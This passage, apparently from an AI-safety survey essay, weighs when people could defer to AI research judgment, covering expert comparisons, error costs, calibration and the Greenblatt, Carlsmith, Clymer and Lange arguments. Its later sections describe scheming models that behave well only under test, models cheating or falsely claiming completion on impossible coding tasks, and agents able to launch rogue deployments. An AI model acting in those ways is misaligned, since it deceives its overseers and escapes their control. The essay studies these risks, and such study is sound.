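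Practice can also change a human score. In TasteVal, the monitor's rejection rate for the experts' experiment descriptions was 69% lower in their last ten hours of processor time than in their first ten, so the experts were still learning the system during the test. Giving them a practice problem first would have separated their research judgment from their skill at writing for an AI coder.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* relates these problems to Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. A person or model may have the ability a test is meant to measure but still score low because of how researchers gave the test.

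### What a fair comparison would report

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, point out that machine learning has lacked an agreed method for measuring human performance. They also complain that some studies omit how many people took part or how expert they were. McCaslin and colleagues address both omissions in their reporting standard. They ask studies to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. They also ask how the study elicited the participants' performance and how the participants' test differed from the model's, for example if people answered only the questions in their own field.

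The standard covers chemical and biological tests, but its authors say that much of it applies elsewhere, including to tests of whether AI can improve itself. The standard concerns reporting, so a weak study could meet it by describing its weaknesses clearly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and omitted others.

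A study of research judgment that measures agreement should say so, describe whose opinions supplied the reference answers, and check at least some of those answers against results. It should report a typical expert's score alongside that of a panel or the best attempt, and compare the model's average with the experts' average and the model's best of three with the experts' best of three. People and models should answer the same questions. The margin of error should account for overlapping questions and the small number of experts, and the study should report how much the result changes under other reasonable filters.

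TASTE and TasteVal already meet much of this standard. Baig and colleagues describe their recruitment, report how their filters affect agreement, and offer their data to other safety researchers on request. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their experts' backgrounds, preparation, working time and cost, but their main table gives only the best human attempt on each problem. They could list the final score and hours for all 24 attempts without revealing the problems, which would let readers work out whether Opus 4.8 had already outperformed the typical expert.

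## What would a model have to show before people could defer to its judgment?

A model that beats experts on a fair test is worth consulting, but people need more evidence before they defer to it by acting on its judgment without checking it independently. A test score doesn't show how harmful the model's mistakes would be, or whether it will judge the same way once real decisions depend on it. A comparison with experts can provide only a small part of the evidence people would need before handing over nearly all research decisions.

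### Degrees of deference

A researcher who asks a model for a second opinion still decides for herself. The model can help her even if its judgment is worse than hers, as long as its answers sometimes include something she missed and she can recognise when they are right. If she always follows its recommendation on one kind of decision, such as which small experiments to run overnight, she is deferring to it, and its judgment on those decisions has to be good enough without hers.

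In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes near-total deference, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other dangers and make strategic decisions. He sees deference as a spectrum and expects developers to defer on some tasks well before they defer on everything. At the far end, people would have no safeguards that still worked if the systems were working against them.

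People can come to defer more to a model without deciding to. A researcher who approves 200 experiment plans in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she is deferring to the model on most of them. Good automated research doesn't require people to step back completely, though. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith points out that people could let an automated research process run, evaluate its work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

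### When the more accurate judge costs more

Suppose a model and an expert judge the same 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. The model wrongly approves 8 flawed proposals and wrongly rejects 2 sound ones, so it is right 90% of the time. The expert wrongly approves 3 and wrongly rejects 12, so she is right 85% of the time. If a false rejection costs 1 unit and a false approval costs 20, the totals are:

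model's cost = 8 × 20 + 2 = 162

expert's cost = 3 × 20 + 12 = 72

The model is more accurate, but its mistakes cause more than twice as much loss as hers. The laboratory would lose less by rejecting all 100 proposals, for a loss of 80, than by following the model. Following the model is better than following her only if a false approval does less than twice as much harm as a false rejection. That may well be true of small experiments, where a false approval wastes an hour of computer time and a false rejection could lose a discovery. It is unlikely to be true of a decision to release an AI system that may be unsafe.

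Real judges differ in this way too. The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues tested had the same balanced accuracy as a human committee but made the opposite kind of mistake.

The laboratory could try to make the model stricter. If the model gave each proposal a probability p of being sound, the expected loss would be 20(1 − p) from approving it and p from rejecting it. The two are equal when p is 20/21, so the laboratory should approve only proposals that the model rates above about 95%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Being stricter also can't make up for weak judgment. When Ho and colleagues told models to be strict about research plans, the models approved fewer unsound plans but also rejected most of the sound ones.

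### Shared mistakes and unfamiliar cases

An expert's three false approvals affect her own laboratory, but a model used by many laboratories would approve the same flawed proposals in all of them. Asking more copies of the model wouldn't help much, just as a panel gains little when its members make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when people combine evidence from several studies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers by AI agents, each of which suggests that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose that each study has a 30% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, all ten will clear it about 6 times in a million. But suppose they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and none of them can detect the danger if the assumption is false. Then all ten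 will clear a dangerous model at least 5% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these hidden dependencies than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods.

A good score on one kind of decision is also weak evidence of good judgment on other kinds. Much of what GPT-4.1 had learned about management research did not carry over when Gong and colleagues tested it on other social sciences. Even within one field, the share of flawed proposals can change. If half of the 100 proposals in the example were flawed and both judges kept the same error rates, the model would approve 20 flawed proposals and the expert 7 or 8. The share of flawed proposals could easily rise once a laboratory relied on the model, since people and other models would learn what kind of proposal it approves.

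Random audits can catch some of these problems. Suppose a laboratory wants no more than 1% of the model's approvals to be mistakes. If auditors check 300 approvals at random and find no mistakes, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that it has met the target, since a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A laboratory could collect 300 outcomes from small experiments within weeks. But it may start only a few research programmes a year and learn years later whether they were good choices, so it could never collect that many outcomes for research programmes.

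### Greenblatt's requirements

Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems with the ability and judgment of top human experts in safety research, although he says nobody really knows what level would be enough. The systems would also have to apply that ability faithfully to work that people can't check, and not be "scheming", which means hiding their real aims to gain power. Comparisons with experts can test some of these requirements much better than others.

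| Requirement | Can a comparison with experts test it? |
|---|---|
| Research skill, including on messy conceptual problems | Yes, where someone knows the answer; elsewhere it measures only agreement with experts |
| Accurate beliefs and good calibration | Yes, on questions whose answers become known |
| Good strategic decisions with little feedback | Barely; forecasting is a rough substitute |
| Real effort on work that nobody can check | No; people have to extrapolate from work they can check |
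| The same quality over years' worth of work | Partly, through long trial projects |
| No hidden aims, and acceptance of correction and shutdown | No; a system with hidden aims could score just as well |

Long trials are more practical than they may sound, because AI systems work quickly. If the systems would later work alone for five months, a one-month trial would be a fifth as long. At 50 times human speed, they would do about four years' worth of human work in that month. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is judging the result, since people might need many months or even years to check that much conceptual research.

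Greenblatt suggests looking for problems that someone has already solved but whose solutions the model hasn't seen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unpublished research of the kind that is hardest to check, and a model could try to reproduce or improve on it. Developers could also train several versions of a model with deliberately weak supervision, then test them on tasks that only stronger supervision can grade. If the versions with weaker supervision do much worse, the real model will probably also do worse on tasks that are beyond the best supervision available. Greenblatt expects these tests to give developers useful signals but not high assurance.

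A model that scores higher isn't always a better one to defer to. Greenblatt would start with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

His bar for deferring is also relative. He is writing mainly about developers who are running out of time, though he would much prefer them to have more. He thinks they should defer once their best guess is that deferring is safer than the alternatives, even if it is still very risky. A decision to defer under this rule might therefore only mean that the other options looked worse, not that the model had met a fixed standard.

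### From work people can check to work they can't

Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that is easier to evaluate. In some work, people only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they have to judge arguments by thinking about them, and he thinks humanity has a much weaker record at this. He would first automate the alignment research that people can check, then use the extra labour to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

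The results so far roughly fit his ordering. The best models did well against experts on the scored problems in TasteVal, while AI agents given open research questions wrote papers that specialists rejected. But a single experiment can involve both checkable and conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues note that even a routine search for bad behaviour in a model involves choosing which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the records.

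Most sciences can recover from bad judgments of this kind because later results expose them. Physicists gave up the aether, the substance they had thought carried light waves, after experiments and a better theory undermined it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, since an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Carlsmith's plan is therefore most convincing for research whose mistakes can be found easily and before they do any damage.

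Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, proposes a way to extend trust further. Developers would reward a model for how it reasons, for example whether it changes its mind by the right amount when it sees new evidence, using questions on which its graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. They would then test the method by withholding everything written after, say, 2020 and checking whether the model could forecast later events and rediscover the main findings of several fields. If it did this better than people, Clymer would trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows, provided it wasn't seriously misaligned.

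Testing a model on questions that people have settled since 2020 would be much better than measuring its agreement with experts, but the test would be biased toward questions that people were able to settle. A model could do very well on these and still be poor at questions that no experiment or consensus ever settles, which are the ones where people most need help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, made a related objection in the comments on another of Clymer's essays, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He imagines a funder that holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong about AI risk, but whose judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. He asks why a model trained on those verdicts would ever reveal the funder's mistakes. Clymer answers that developers should train models to imitate how people improve their opinions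 over time, rather than the opinions themselves. That would help if the graders could recognise good reasoning even when they disliked its conclusion. Yudkowsky's judges couldn't, and the disagreement is largely about how many real graders are like them.

### Keeping one's own reasons

Even if a model has proved more reliable than an expert, it isn't obvious that she should ignore her own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out, and then rejects, the argument that she should ignore them because any attempt to mix her judgment with the model's will make her less accurate. Suppose she is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the model will be right about four out of five times when they do. She can improve on the model only if she can tell which disagreements she is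 right about.

Lange thinks that an expert can sometimes hold back from following a model with a good record. She may know something that the model didn't consider, and its record makes it easy to assume that it considered everything. He thinks she should treat its verdict as a strong reason alongside her own. She would normally follow it, but would hold back if the question lies outside the area where the model has proved itself, if there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors, if an equally reliable person or AI disagrees with it, or if she has a reason that it plausibly overlooked. Lange also argues that staying involved would help experts keep their skills.

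This rule seems sensible for reading medical scans, which Lange considers close to meeting the conditions for deference. It would allow much less deference in research judgment, where equally qualified experts often disagree. Unless a laboratory had shown that the model was more reliable than all of these experts, their disagreements would keep suspending deference, and people could defer to the model mainly on choices where everyone already agreed.

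A model may also judge accurately but want something different. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, illustrate this with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. Her adviser Bob gets to learn one of the two values that are not in the box, but his own payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal probability. Going through the possible cases gives these averages for Alice:

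| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice, without Bob's information | 2.00 |
| Bob | 1.92 |
| Alice, with Bob's information | 2.33 |

Bob knows more than Alice, but she does slightly worse by letting him choose than by choosing herself. She does best if he tells her what he knows and she decides. The same could be true of a model that forecasts experimental results well but is poor at judging which results are worth having. A laboratory could then use the model's forecasts but choose the experiments itself.

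Herrmann and colleagues prove that someone willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must also be willing to accept its preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants. That requires near-perfect alignment. If she delegates only certain decisions, she can accept a less aligned agent, because its better information or access to more opportunities may outweigh the misalignment. For example, a model that screens thousands of ideas nobody would otherwise have time to read could be worth using even if it judges each one less well than an expert would.

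This result looks worse for near-total deference than Greenblatt's essay does, since he thinks imperfectly aligned systems might be good enough if they went on to improve their own alignment. The two are compatible because the theorem concerns an agent worth trusting with every decision, while Greenblatt compares the overall results of deferring and not deferring. The theorem also assumes that both sides consistently maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true of people or neural networks.

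### Behaviour when the stakes are real

Every test of judgment assumes that the model will judge in the same way after the test. A scheming model might give excellent answers for years, then give one bad answer when it mattered. Adding more questions wouldn't help if the model could tell that it was being tested. Greenblatt assumes in most of his essay that developers have already solved this problem by other means. If they haven't, passing his tests wouldn't show that a model is safe to defer to.

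Developers can look for such behaviour by giving a model an apparent chance to cheat or seize power unobserved, or by making a test resemble real use as closely as possible. But it is hard to know how to respond if they find it. One commenter on Clymer's essay argued that training a model to stop scheming would probably just make it better at hiding the scheming. Clymer replied that developers could train against one detection method and use another to check whether the scheming had stopped. The commenter doubted that developers could tell real progress from a detector that no longer worked.

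Smaller changes in behaviour could also matter. Kanke's models, for example, might have ranked their experiments more carefully if the ranking had counted. Models also cut corners more often when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Some open research questions can't be answered in the time available, so a model's record on solvable problems may be a poor guide to how honestly it reports on open ones.

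### Holding people to the same standard

Human experts would fail many of these requirements too. Conference committees reject about half of the papers that another committee would accept. Nobody has tested whether the people who choose research programmes are good at it, so if a proven record were required, nobody could make those choices.

Greenblatt uses this argument against the worry that AI systems can't be trusted on questions that divide safety researchers. Researchers would still disagree if people did all the work, so he thinks their disagreement counts against deferring to AI only when the alternative doesn't depend on today's researchers. He names four prominent people in the field who disagree enormously and says judgment like any of theirs would probably be good enough. Clymer similarly argues that a model can be acceptable even if it flatters its users a little or has some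 biases, as long as it is no worse in these ways than the people it replaces.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection from models, but it doesn't follow that people should trust a model on the same amount of evidence as they would a person. Employers can learn a lot from a few interviews and a trial project because they already know how people's abilities and habits vary, and Greenblatt concedes that nobody knows this nearly as well for AI systems. A critic of Clymer's proposal made a similar point about goals. People have long experience of how other people change their minds, as when a lawyer gives up his career to become a monk, but very little of how an AI system's goals might shift.

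A model's mistakes may also be harder to catch than a person's, partly because some would be mistakes no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Developers also train models by rewarding work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

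It is reasonable to require the same accuracy from a model as from the people it would replace, but more proof of it. The extra proof matters less for decisions that people can easily reverse.

### People and models together

A laboratory that doesn't trust either judge alone could require both to approve a proposal. In the 100-proposal example, if the model and the expert make independent mistakes, the laboratory will approve about 1.2 flawed proposals and reject about 13.7 sound ones on average. The cost falls to about 38, roughly half of the 72 for the expert alone. But if the model approves all three flawed proposals that the expert misses, and the expert rejects both sound ones that the model rejects, the cost stays at 72. The value of adding a model therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the expert, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

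There is little evidence from people actually working with models, and it doesn't show that people reliably take good advice. Students who could consult a chatbot while forecasting the results of a behavioural study still did far worse than the chatbot's underlying model did alone. In the AAAI trial, few committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

In the journal test by Gong and colleagues, someone who always knew whether to believe the editors or the fine-tuned models would have scored about 16 percentage points higher than the models alone. This gives a rough idea of how much combining the two could help. The study doesn't show whether anyone could tell which to believe, and without that ability the combination might be no better than the models alone.

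People could also trust a model too much. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers who must check a lot of AI-generated research quickly will miss more of its mistakes. They propose an experiment that would help measure both problems. People without specialist knowledge would work with AI agents on research problems that experts had solved after the models' training data ended, and the researchers would vary how the teams divided and reviewed the work.

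### What laboratories do now

Kanke reports that METR found no sign that leading laboratories were letting agents make their largest research decisions in early 2026. For that assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used AI internally.

That finding depends partly on what the companies chose to share. They could withdraw without public notice and could remove or anonymise their non-public information before publication. The finding also covers only one month, from 16 February to 16 March, and practice may have changed since. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026.

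The same report gives a reason for caution about handing over more. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents couldn't have made these deployments very hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially within months.

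Formal authority over research agendas may also be a poor measure of deference. A researcher who asks a model every morning what to try next may follow nearly all of its suggestions, even though her laboratory has never given it any authority. Records of how often researchers reject a model's suggestions, and how those decisions turn out, would better show how far they already defer.
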